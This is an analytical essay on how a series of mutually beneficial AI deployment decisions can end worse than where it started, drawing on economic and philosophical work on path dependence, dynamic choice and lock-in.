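# Path dependence in AI deployment: how steps that benefit everyone involved can lead to a worse outcome

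## How a chain of improvements can end badly

Path dependence means that later options or outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier choices. Economists developed the idea to explain how technologies and standards win out, and people who study artificial intelligence now apply it to deployment decisions, such as when a laboratory releases a model, a hospital adopts it, or a government buys it. A step is a decision to develop, release, adopt or extend an AI system with earlier decisions already in place. It is mutually beneficial if it leaves each party to the decision better off than refusing it at that moment would. A toy example with invented numbers is enough to show that a series of mutually beneficial steps need not leave the people who take them better off than they were at the outset.

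### A hospital and its supplier

In a hypothetical example, a hospital and a company that sells it AI systems always receive equal payoffs, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Without AI, each gets 10 per period, the starting baseline. In the first period, the company offers software that drafts clinical notes. If the hospital accepts, each gets 12.

By period two the hospital has let its transcription staff go, and the company is paying to maintain an ageing product for one customer. Staying put now gives each of them 8, while extending the software to triage gives 9, so they extend it. By period three the experienced triage nurses have left too. The hospital and the company face the same choice again, but staying put now gives each of them 5 and extending gives 6.

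| Period | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting | Gain over refusing | Compared with the starting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | +1 | −4 |

At each step, accepting gives a higher payoff than refusing, yet the payoff goes from 10 to 12, then to 9, and then to 6. The three acceptances raise it by 4 in total (from 10 to 12, 8 to 9, and 5 to 6). Between steps, however, it falls from 12 to 8 and then from 9 to 5, a total of 8, which leaves a net loss of 4. The two parties don't count these drops when they compare accepting with refusing.

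Suppose the old arrangement would have kept yielding 10 per period without AI. Over three periods it would have yielded 30, compared with 27 on the path they took. After two periods they were still ahead, 21 to 20. A hospital that could foresee all three offers would turn down the first, but one that could not would make no error in comparing 12 with 10.

### The puzzle

This is odd, because if each state were better for everyone than the one before, by a single unchanging standard, the last state would be better for everyone than the first. Let S0 be the situation before any AI, let S1, S2 and S3 be the situations after each step, and let u(S) measure how good a situation is for one of the parties. If u(S1) > u(S0), u(S2) > u(S1) and u(S3) > u(S2), then u(S3) > u(S0). The same holds for every party and for chains of any length, whatever the facts about hospitals or software, because "greater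 than" is transitive.

So a chain that ends badly must break one of the conditions in that sentence, or "badly" must mean something other than "worse than the first state". The hospital's chain breaks a condition because S2, at 9, is worse than S1, at 12. The parties compared 9 with 8, which was the right comparison for their decision but not for judging the whole path.

### Six gaps in the reasoning

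The hospital is in trouble because its payoff from refusing falls along the way, from 10 to 8 to 5. Bargaining theorists call this payoff the disagreement point, and it is all that bargaining guarantees anyone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humanity and advanced AI as two bargaining parties, and distinguishes what humans had before AI from what they would get if bargaining failed. In the model, humans had about 0.63 before AI, and they lose some fraction of it if there is no agreement. If that fraction is a quarter, humans would accept anything above about 0.47. They would prefer any deal between 0.47 and 0.63 to no deal, even though it would leave them worse off than before AI. If they lost nothing by refusing, there would be no such deals. Mohseni grants this, but replies that humans can lose without a war, because an AI that outbids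 them for land, energy and materials already reduces what they keep.

Counting benefits over too short a period can produce a similar surprise, even without bargaining. The hospital comes out ahead with the software if benefits are counted over two periods, but behind if they are counted over three. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, give a mathematical model in which AI help improves a person's performance at first, but delegating erodes their skill and can later leave their performance below what it would have been with no AI. The model does not establish how often this happens in real workplaces.

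Mutually beneficial steps can also harm people who have no part in agreeing to them. In a modified version of the example, the hospital and supplier each rise from 10 to 12 to 13 to 14, while patients, who are not part of the agreement, lose 5 at each step. The hospital and supplier gain 8 between them, but the patients lose 15. Economists call such a loss to outsiders an externality. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a case in which each user saves effort by handing work to AI, while undetected errors spread and collective outcomes decline. Many of the people harmed in this case are users themselves, because other users' decisions affect them but they have no part in making those decisions.

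Every step on a path can be an improvement, yet another path might have led somewhere better. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) raises the worry that when AI speeds up work within existing scientific frameworks, it makes them more productive and so harder to abandon for better ones. Transitivity doesn't answer this worry, because it implies only that the last state is better than earlier states on the same path. The problem arises only if there is a better framework to find, which is hard to establish before anyone has found it.

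A step can also look good given what people know now, yet close off choices that later information would have made valuable. A hospital that scraps its paper fallback saves money, but learns how much it needed the fallback only when the first long outage comes. It gave up option value, the extra worth of an action that keeps later choices open while information is still arriving. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies this idea to AI: people make early deployment choices when the consequences are hardest to predict, and those choices can permanently affect which stable pattern of behaviour a society settles into.

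The remaining gap opens when the chooser's standard changes. The hospital's managers, for example, might at first care most about the time doctors spend with patients, but after some years of using dashboards care most about throughput. Each step may be an improvement by the standard they hold when they take it. But there may be no single standard by which every step is an improvement, so the transitivity argument doesn't apply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises an AI case from the literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow erosion of human influence over society's main systems. In this case, an influx of AI-generated content transforms how culture evolves. People who grow up in the changed culture may well judge the next system by that culture's values. It is then hard to say whether the outcome is bad, since the people living with it may like it, and no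 one who would have hated it is left.

Jedlička himself thinks that stories of gradual decline are too smooth. In the two accounts he examines most closely, feedback only reinforces the risk, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, conflict and changes in public attitude to redirect or even reverse some of these paths. The same criticism applies to the hospital example, in which no nurses' union objects in period two and no rival supplier makes an offer worth 11 in period three. The example is a reason to think that a chain of mutually beneficial steps can end below its start, but not that such chains usually do.

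### Path dependence and lock-in

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) traces the term to the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. He observes that it has since come to cover almost any process with signs of increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* reserves the term more narrowly for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, as distinct from those in which only recent history does.

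The broad definition is more useful for AI deployment, and the hospital example meets it because the payoff from refusing depends on the hospital's earlier steps. In period three, a hospital that took the first two steps gets 5 from refusing, while one that took none gets 10. If an outside funder restored every hospital to 10 at the start of each period, the earlier steps would no longer matter and the slide could not happen.

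Lock-in is a stronger condition. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, treats it as the strict form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. That definition is a little too strict for this report, because a hospital can nearly always switch software off if it accepts some loss. Lock-in is better defined as a state that persists either because those who could leave it would lose more than they gained by leaving, or because leaving has become impossible.

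Suppose that after period three each side could restore the old arrangement for a one-off cost of 20. Going back would raise its payoff from 6 to 10, a gain of 4 per period. If the parties look four periods ahead, the gain totals 16 and they keep the new arrangement, but if they look six periods ahead, it totals 24 and they go back. Lock-in can therefore depend on how far ahead the parties look. If the restoration cost were 2, there would be almost no lock-in, but there would be just as much path dependence. Lock-in is also not bad in itself, since a hospital can be locked into a good state, such as one with a payoff of 15.

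### Worse than what?

"Worse than the start" compares the end of a path with its beginning, while "worse than the alternative" compares it with the end of another available path. People often confuse the two, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose a hospital's path runs 10, 12, 13, 14, but another supplier's system, less impressive in its first year, would have given 10, 11, 14, 18. The hospital never falls below its starting baseline, yet it finishes 4 below what it could have had. It may never find out, because nobody forecast the other path.

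In the 10, 12, 9, 6 example, the old arrangement might not have stayed at 10. If neighbouring hospitals adopt the software regardless and draw away staff and patients, a hospital without it could eventually fall to 4. Ending at 6 is then worse than the start but better than refusing the software, so advising the hospital to refuse would have been a mistake. Evidence that people are worse off than before a technology arrived therefore does not settle whether they should have turned it down.

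The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. Mohseni is testing the hope that humans will gain from their relationship with AI, and so compares outcomes with the world before AI. Mohseni adds that some outcomes would rate differently under a standard of fair division.

### Kahn and the Ithaca railway

The worry is older than modern AI. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, described it in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, prompted by the loss of the passenger railway at Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weathers. Travellers took the car, the bus or the plane in good conditions and relied on the train in bad ones. The line did not earn enough to continue, so the railway shut it down (in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016). The closure dismayed the commuters.

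Kahn attributed the loss of the train service to a mismatch in the size of decisions. Each traveller decided only about one trip, while the railway made a single, more or less permanent decision for everybody. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large outcome X, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X if asked. Each trip by car also contributed to the end of the train service, though the driver did not intend this and no single trip noticeably affected the line's survival.

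Kahn also proposed a test, in which each resident would ask how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He held that the closure was a market failure to the extent that this pledge exceeded what they actually spent on tickets. His evidence that it did was his own introspection, which is weak support. The test also omits the cost of running the train. Pledges above ticket sales mean that revenue understated the train's value, but keeping it was worthwhile only if the pledges would have covered that cost. A town can sincerely regret losing a service even if it would not have paid enough to keep it.

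The argument does not depend on Ithaca, however. Living Economics, an economics website, summarises Kahn's essay and extends the story to American railways generally, where the benefit of refusing also falls. As travellers moved to cars and planes, railways found it harder to attract capital and competent managers, service got worse, and driving became the more sensible choice for the remaining passengers. Even as congestion grew, people might keep preferring cars as long as the trains got worse faster than the roads did. The summary adds that such purchases can change consumers' tastes as well as their options.

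*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to ecology, with examples that include the loss of prime farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. No one decided to halve the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts either, but almost half of them disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts.

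Foresight is a more promising remedy for the hospital than for Ithaca. The hospital and its supplier are only two parties, so they could look ahead together and decline the first offer. In Ithaca, even a traveller who foresaw the closure would have had little reason to take the train on a sunny day, because one ticket would not have kept it running.

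## What foresight changes: myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that refusing an offer ends the talks and fixes each party's payoff at what it gets from refusing. Looking ahead would then gain the hospital and its supplier 3 each over three periods. Refusing the first offer gives each of them 10 in every period. Refusing the second gives each 12 in the first period and 8 in each of the next two, because the transcription staff have gone by then.

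### The hospital example solved backwards

Backward induction means working out the last decision first and using the answer to work out the one before it. In period three, accepting gives 6 and refusing gives 5, so the two parties would accept. In period two, accepting is therefore worth 9 now plus 6 later, or 15, while refusing is worth 8 in each period, or 16, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer is then worth 12 plus 16, or 28, while refusing it is worth 30, so they should refuse it.

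Someone who reasons like this is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts their own and others' later choices and picks the best step given those predictions. A myopic chooser takes the best next step without predicting later choices, so myopic parties accept all three offers and end with 27.

A little foresight helps the parties only partly. If they count only the current period and the next, they accept the software at the outset because it still comes out ahead over two periods. A year later they can also count period three, so they stop, with a total of 28. If competition from other hospitals reduced the value of the old arrangement to 8 after the first period, refusing would total only 26, so a sophisticated chooser would take the first step and then stop.

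The two parties could also agree to use only the note-drafting software, with each paying 1 per period to keep a fallback. The hospital would keep a few transcribers on part-time contracts, and the supplier would maintain the old product. If this holds the value of the software at 12, each party gets 11 per period and 33 in total, which is more than either would get by accepting everything or refusing everything.

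But somebody has to keep paying. If the managers in period two look only at that year's accounts, they will stop the payments, because stopping gives them 12 instead of 11. By period three the staff will have left, the product will have aged, and the choice will again be between 5 and 6.

| Path | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three offers | 12 | 9 | 6 | 27 |
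| Accept the first, refuse the second | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Accept the first, stop paying for the fallback in period two | 11 | 12 | 6 | 29 |
| Refuse the first offer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Accept the first, keep paying for the fallback | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |

Anyone in period one who foresaw the end of the payments would refuse the first offer and settle for 30. To get 33, the parties need to be resolute choosers, who adopt a plan and keep to it even when a later step looks better on its own.

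The managers' short-term view causes the worse outcome here. People who cared about all three periods would keep paying in period two without needing resolve, because saving 1 then would lose them 5 in the next period. (They would skip the payment in period three and finish with 34, but only because the example ends there.) Foresight and resolve lead to different choices only when the people who choose later want something different from the people who made the plan.

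### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond gave the standard example of such a change in his 1976 article *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. A potential addict is deciding whether to try a drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. He knows that once he has started, he will prefer carrying on to stopping.

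A myopic chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser sees that he would not carry out the plan to stop, so he rules it out and abstains. A resolute chooser tries the drug and stops. The case of the hospital with the short-sighted managers has the same structure. Keeping up the fallback corresponds to trying the drug and stopping, refusing the software corresponds to abstaining, and letting the fallback lapse corresponds to addiction.

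The distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice is older than Hammond's article. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) traces it to the economist Robert Strotz, who dealt mostly with people who overvalue consumption in the near future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always plans to save for retirement but, when the time comes, prefers one more small indulgence. Her preference changes as the indulgence gets close and changes back once it has passed, so she can predict the change.

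*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which a naive planner (economists' other name for a myopic one) and a sophisticated planner choose the same plan and never revise it, even though their tastes change. Under those conditions, an observer couldn't tell from a planner's behaviour whether the planner was naive or sophisticated.

### Should anyone keep to a plan they no longer like?

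McClennen thinks so, and the philosopher David Gauthier agrees. On their view, a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves their concerns, which can differ from picking the best action at every moment. A hospital that sticks to its plans gets 33, while one that recalculates every year, and knows that it will, gets 30, so recalculating is worse by the hospital's own standard. Even the short-sighted managers of period two do better in a resolute hospital. They get 11 that year under the plan, but would get 10 if their predecessors had refused the software for fear of what their successors would do.

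But by period two their predecessors have already accepted, and the managers can't undo that. They are choosing between 12 and 11. It is hard to see why they should follow an old plan if they don't care about the year after.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle strengthens this objection. A billionaire will pay a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, that person intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so drinking in the afternoon would bring only the illness. Someone who expects to refuse for that reason will struggle to form the intention tonight. Gauthier and McClennen accept that, on their view, a person who did well to adopt the plan ought to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who find this absurd count it against the theory.

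Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, makes the more cautious proposal that, other things being equal, a rational planner avoids changing a plan if they will regret the change once the plan is over. The retirement saver will regret her indulgences, so she should keep saving. A person who takes the million and pours the toxin away will have nothing to regret the next morning. The hospital looks more like the saver, since it will have 6 in period three when it could have had 11, but Bratman's test applies only if the people who stopped the payments are still there to regret it.

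Sticking to a plan is easier to justify when the options can't be ranked. The philosopher John Broome imagines Abraham deciding whether to obey God and sacrifice Isaac. Neither obeying nor saving his son is better, but the two are not equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out, and he may reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. Yet setting out and turning back is worse than staying at home, because it damages the trust between father and son. A habit of finishing what he starts would prevent this without ever requiring him to choose an option he thinks worse. Similarly, a hospital that can't rank doctors' time with patients against throughput could pay to install a system and then pay to remove it.

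A chooser without much resolve can also bind herself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The retirement saver can join a scheme that takes money from her pay, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If a contract could oblige both parties to keep up the fallback, and it cost each of them less than 3 over the three periods, a sophisticated hospital and supplier would sign it and take the first step. In practice, binding commitments seem a better answer than McClennen's, because they work even if managers aren't persuaded by a theory of rationality.

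### The self-torturer

In the hospital example, the payoffs fall between decisions. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who seems to end up badly off even though his payoffs never fall in this way. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agonising. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. Before each decision he can try out all the settings, so he knows what lies ahead.

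Every week the next setting looks better than the current one because it feels the same and pays more. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would give it all back to return to 0. Unlike the hospital, he could have stopped at any point and kept everything he had gained.

According to Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Quinn concluded that the man's preferences are intransitive. The man prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. If a rational person can have such preferences, no function u(S) represents them, so the proof that a chain of improvements must end above its start does not apply to that person.

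The usual case against intransitive preferences is the money pump. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by enough to pay a dollar for each swap. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C, and ends up with the same computer and $97. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, replies that neither having such preferences nor choosing according to them is irrational. This is hard to accept in the case of the self-torturer, because his weekly choices take him to the last setting on the dial, which he would never pick if asked to choose one setting from the whole dial.

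Perhaps, then, he has misjudged how the settings feel. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest giving the self-torturer a trial period in which he describes the pain at each setting repeatedly and in varying order. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. Since the lowest and highest settings feel different, the frequencies must change between some neighbouring settings. He should take this change as evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the money.

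Tenenbaum and Raffman make several objections to this in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The man may care only about how he feels now, and a difference in how often he would use a word at other times doesn't change that. The puzzle also remains if he can feel each step, because a large sum still seems worth a slight extra pain. I think they are right about this, so poor perception can't be the whole explanation.

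They also offer a version about risk, in which each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The smoker always prefers to have the next cigarette but would not accept the total risk from a lifetime of smoking. There is no hidden tipping point, because every choice is the same. If each step carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred steps is about 63%.

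Under ordinary expected-value reasoning, anyone who accepts each step must also accept the whole series. Suppose each step brings a benefit v and a chance p of a loss L. One step is worth taking if v > pL. Over n steps, the chance of the loss is at most np, so the expected loss is at most npL, which is less than the total benefit, nv. Someone who accepts each 1% risk but rejects the 63% risk from 100 such steps has probably been treating 1% as zero, unless later steps are worth less than earlier ones. Tenenbaum and Raffman, however, think that a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits is plainly rational, and that a theory which permits only "always" or "never" must be missing something.

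Their own account starts from the observation that most human projects are vague. Writing a book doesn't require working on any particular morning, and on many mornings there is something nicer to do, but a writer who always does the nicer thing writes no book. Avoiding a life of pain is a similar project. It requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere and permits him to turn down an offer that would be best at that moment, but it doesn't determine where he should stop. They still want to say that a single offer on its own is worth taking. Their example is Barry, whose bad back hurts as much as some setting by which the self-torturer should already have stopped. If a trustworthy laboratory offers Barry $100,000 for one injection that will worsen the pain imperceptibly, with no further offers to follow, surely he may accept.

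Elson thinks the puzzle is a version of the old paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet five grains are not a heap. So the principle that one grain never matters must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Likewise, "one more turn is always worth it" is false somewhere on the dial.

He illustrates this with exact figures. Each setting earns the man money worth 5 units, and the total harm from pain is roughly 1.333 to the power of the setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of harm, so it is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.9, so it is not. From setting 16 on, the man is worse off than at 0. Harm rises very steeply in this example, but net benefit would also peak if a gentler curve were spread over 1,000 settings. Real pain and real money have no such exact values, so the peak is blurred, and the man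 can honestly find no setting at which stopping is clearly right. Taking the best step each time is still good advice, but he can't tell when the best step is to stop.

The two views disagree about Barry's case. Elson's view implies that at some level of pain a person should turn down the money for one imperceptible increment, even if no more offers will follow. Tenenbaum and Raffman avoid that implication, but their view makes the merits of an offer depend on the series it belongs to. Elson's implication seems easier to accept. If the pain and money at each setting have some value, the changes in value from one setting to the next must add up to the total change, so a total loss means that at least one turn was a loss. The self-torturer case is weak evidence that rational preferences can be intransitive, but much better evidence that a person can foresee the whole series and still find no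 obvious place to stop. That is a reason to choose a stopping point early and keep to it.

### When foresight blocks a good reform

Groups can face another problem, because a decision today may change who decides tomorrow. In the simplest example from Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), an elite controls an absolute monarchy. The elite and the middle class would both do better under a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class the power to bring in full democracy, which suits the middle class best and the elite worst.

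Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite gets 10 per period under absolute monarchy, 12 under constitutional monarchy and 6 under democracy, while the middle class gets 10, 13 and 15. A myopic elite reforms, gets 12 for one period and then gets 6 in every later period. A sophisticated elite anticipates the move to democracy. If it weighs each period at β times the one before, keeping absolute monarchy is worth 10 per period on average, and reforming is worth 12(1 − β) + 6β. Reform is better for the elite only if β is below one third, so an elite that cares even moderately about the future blocks it.

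In the general result, which uses the same backward reasoning, an arrangement is stable if the people with the power to change it don't prefer any other stable arrangement. Democracy is stable because the middle class rules there and likes it, while the middle class would turn a constitutional monarchy into a democracy. The elite must therefore choose between absolute monarchy and democracy, and it keeps absolute monarchy. The theorem assumes that participants are patient and that preferences don't run in circles, and it doesn't show how often real groups get stuck this way.

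Foresight without commitment can also lead to a worse outcome. The elite makes no mistake, yet everyone stays at 10 when 12 and 13 were within reach. If the middle class could bind itself to stop at constitutional monarchy, both sides would agree to the change at once. But it can't credibly promise this, because it will be the stronger party when the time comes to keep the promise. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

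The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose its doctors would welcome software that cuts their night work, but installing it would put the administrators in charge of the triage rules. The doctors might vote against the software even though they agree with every argument for it. An outsider who saw only the vote could easily conclude that they didn't understand the benefits.

### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

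The elite and the doctors both rely on a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a step that is harmless or even good in itself because it will lead to a bad one. The elite's argument is good, despite the poor reputation of such arguments. Whether a slippery-slope argument succeeds depends on how likely the later steps are, how much the first step raises that likelihood, and what would be lost by refusing the first step.

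The fallback plan shows how to weigh these. The parties get 33 if the payments continue and 29 if they lapse in period two. With a chance p of a lapse, taking the first step is worth 33 − 4p on average, against 30 for refusing. Refusing is therefore better only if p is above three quarters. An opponent of the software who says "they'll never keep up the fallback" has to show that a lapse is that likely, not just that it could happen.

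Refusing also carries risks. Let q be the chance that competition would reduce the value of the old arrangement to 8 after the first period, which makes refusing worth 30 − 4q. The slope argument then holds only if p − q exceeds three quarters. With an 80% chance of a lapse and a 20% chance of decline from competition, the first step is still worth taking, since it yields 29.8 and refusing yields 29.2. The common mistake is to show that the slide is likely after the first step without considering how likely decline was if the step was refused.

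It also matters who will make the later choices. The self-torturer can turn the dial ten times, take $100,000 and stop, so "never touch the dial" is bad advice unless he has reason to doubt that he will stop. Elson makes a similar point about someone who wants to stay up late and still sleep well. One more minute never seems to ruin the night, but a person who refused to start any such sequence "would never leave [their] bed". The argument against starting is stronger when the later choices belong to other people who have different aims and can't practically be bound, as was the case for the elite.

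Some slippery-slope arguments rest on a blurred boundary rather than a forecast. The reasoning is that nobody can draw a line between letting software draft notes and letting it decide which patients to treat, so anyone who allows the drafting must allow the rest. This is the paradox of the heap, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can be clearly different with no sharp boundary between them. A blurred boundary can still make a slide more likely if each new committee finds it easy to defend going one step further than the last. But that is a claim about how committees behave, and it needs evidence, such as how often they have kept to limits their predecessors set. If they have often failed to, the hospital could refuse the first step, or it could set an enforceable limit and keep the software.

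## Increasing returns and the cost of switching

The hospital in the earlier example got into trouble because its payoffs fell between one decision and the next. Adopters can also end up on the worse of two paths when payoffs only rise and each newcomer does better than the last. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of this in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

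### Arthur's two technologies

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B do the same job and both have increasing returns, perhaps because makers improve a product as they learn from its users, or because users gain from being compatible with each other. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that the model describes real markets, reprint its payoffs in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998). Some of those payoffs are below.

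| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so takes A. That makes A slightly more attractive and leaves B at 4, so every later adopter takes A too. If the first thirty had taken B instead, B would have given the next adopter 13, the same as A gives after thirty adoptions, and beyond thirty B gives more than A does after the same number. After a hundred adoptions of A, a newcomer gets 20, but would have got 34 if the first hundred had all chosen B.

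Persuading someone to choose B also gets more expensive. It would take a subsidy of just over 6 at the start, and just over 16 after a hundred adoptions of A.

The table doesn't show whether an adopter's payoff keeps rising after they adopt. Suppose it stays fixed from then on, and that payoffs rise evenly between the columns. A hundred adopters would then get 1,495 in total from A or 1,885 from B. But the first thirty would get 93 less in total from B than from A, and the benefit would go to those who adopted later. B is better for the group only if more than 61 people eventually adopt, so a town with forty potential users would do better with A.

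Now suppose that payoffs keep rising for existing users, as they do on a telephone network. Once a hundred others have adopted B, every user of B gets 34, including the first. Nobody has to sacrifice anything, but early adopters need to be confident that others will follow.

### How chance can pick the winner

The table is enough to predict that A will win. Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes a version in which the winner is unpredictable because two kinds of adopter with different tastes arrive in random order.

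Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all hospitals are teaching hospitals, which get a value of 10 from system A and 3 from system B. The other half are rural hospitals, which get 4 from A and 7 from B. Each hospital that adopts a system adds 1 to its value for hospitals that choose it later.

At first each hospital chooses the system that suits it, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Once A leads by four hospitals, rural hospitals also do better with A, so every later hospital chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B once it leads by eight, because teaching hospitals then do better with B too.

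The usual formula for random walks gives A a two-thirds chance of winning, and on average the market tips after 32 hospitals have chosen. A is the better system overall, because for any given number of earlier adopters the average hospital gets 2 more from A than from B. So the market has a one-in-three chance of settling on the worse system, even though every hospital makes the best choice open to it. Even someone who knew every hospital's preferences couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which the hospitals would choose.

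Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If each adoption makes a technology less attractive, perhaps because it pushes up the price of materials, newcomers go to whichever technology is behind and early accidents cancel out. Arthur notes that even under increasing returns, two technologies may share the market if the gains from adoption level off. For AI, then, it matters whether a model with millions of users becomes noticeably better for the next customer when it gains another million.

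### The objections of Liebowitz and Margolis

Liebowitz and Margolis object that Arthur's table leaves out the people who could profit from preventing the bad outcome. If a company owned B, it could pay the first thirty adopters a total of 93 to cover their losses, then charge later adopters part of the 483 they gain from using B instead of A. A's owner could offer discounts too, but has less to gain from winning. Arthur had deliberately excluded this by assuming the technologies are open to everyone and nobody sets their prices strategically.

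This is a strong objection to applying the table directly to AI, because companies own most of the leading models and set their prices. But it holds only if the owner can afford the early losses and customers trust the owner not to take back more than the discount once they depend on the product.

They also object that the adopters in the table have no foresight. People who knew all the payoffs and knew that a hundred others were coming would see that everyone would be better off with B. This objection holds if payoffs keep rising for existing users. If they don't, the first adopter still gets 10 from A and 4 from B, even with full knowledge of the future. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can even strengthen the tendency to lock in, since someone who expects A to win has another reason to buy it.

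Another objection is that the table produces a bad outcome only because B starts lower and rises faster, while Liebowitz and Margolis think network effects would usually help rival technologies about equally. But the example with two kinds of hospital doesn't need one system to gain faster than the other, since each adoption adds 1 to the value of whichever system is adopted.

### Three degrees of path dependence

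In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that they think other economists treat as one. They illustrate the claims with VHS and Beta, the rival videotape formats of the 1970s and 1980s.

The path dependence was first-degree if VHS and Beta were equally good, so that early purchases settled which format people used for decades but nobody lost by it. It was second-degree if Beta turned out to be better in ways that nobody could have known at the time, so that buyers might regret choosing VHS but hadn't made a mistake. It was third-degree only if the error was remediable, meaning that people had a feasible way to recognise and reach the better outcome, at the time or later, and didn't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third case as a market failure.

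The standard is useful for deciding whether a government should step in, because governments shouldn't base policy on a better outcome that nobody could have reached at an acceptable cost. But it also makes failures rare partly by definition. If users stay with a worse format because it would cost too much to organise a joint move, Liebowitz and Margolis treat that cost like any other and conclude that switching isn't worth it, even though the users are worse off than they would have been on the other path.

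The standard is also less helpful to someone who has yet to choose. A hospital may know that it will probably regret some part of an AI contract without knowing which part. Any such regret would be of the blameless, second-degree kind, but paying for a trial or a shorter contract could still have been sensible.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that the keys of his machine jammed, so he rearranged the letters to make the typing bars come up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the QWERTY layout and teachers taught it. The economist Paul David made the story famous in 1985. He argued that the layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s was much better, and repeated a claim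 that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining in ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's superiority back to Dvorak himself. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised a US Navy study that seemed to show his keyboard was better, and they judge that its design was rigged in his favour. Other studies found little or no advantage. They add that a large firm could have retrained all its typists without waiting for others to switch, and would have done so if the gains had been large.

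If they are right, QWERTY has lasted for well over a century without slowing typists much. That would remove the model's most famous example without refuting the model. VHS is harder to explain with the model, because Beta had a two-year head start and still lost when it was worse at something its customers cared about. Its smaller cassettes held only an hour of tape at first, which was too short for a film or a football game, and buyers moved quickly to VHS, which could record for longer.

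Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets have no empirical support. Such support would be hard to find even if harmful lock-in were common, because the losing technology usually stops improving. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if engineers had kept working on them. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine could weigh about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more in fuel. This evidence is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is far from showing that drivers are worse off.

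Outside markets, Liebowitz and Margolis are much less confident that people will escape a bad path. Nobody can own a better legal system and sell it at a discount to early adopters, and people who would gain from a change often can't make enforceable deals with those in power. An AI system that a government writes into its procedures is therefore at greater risk of lock-in than one that competes for customers each year.

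### Does a warning help?

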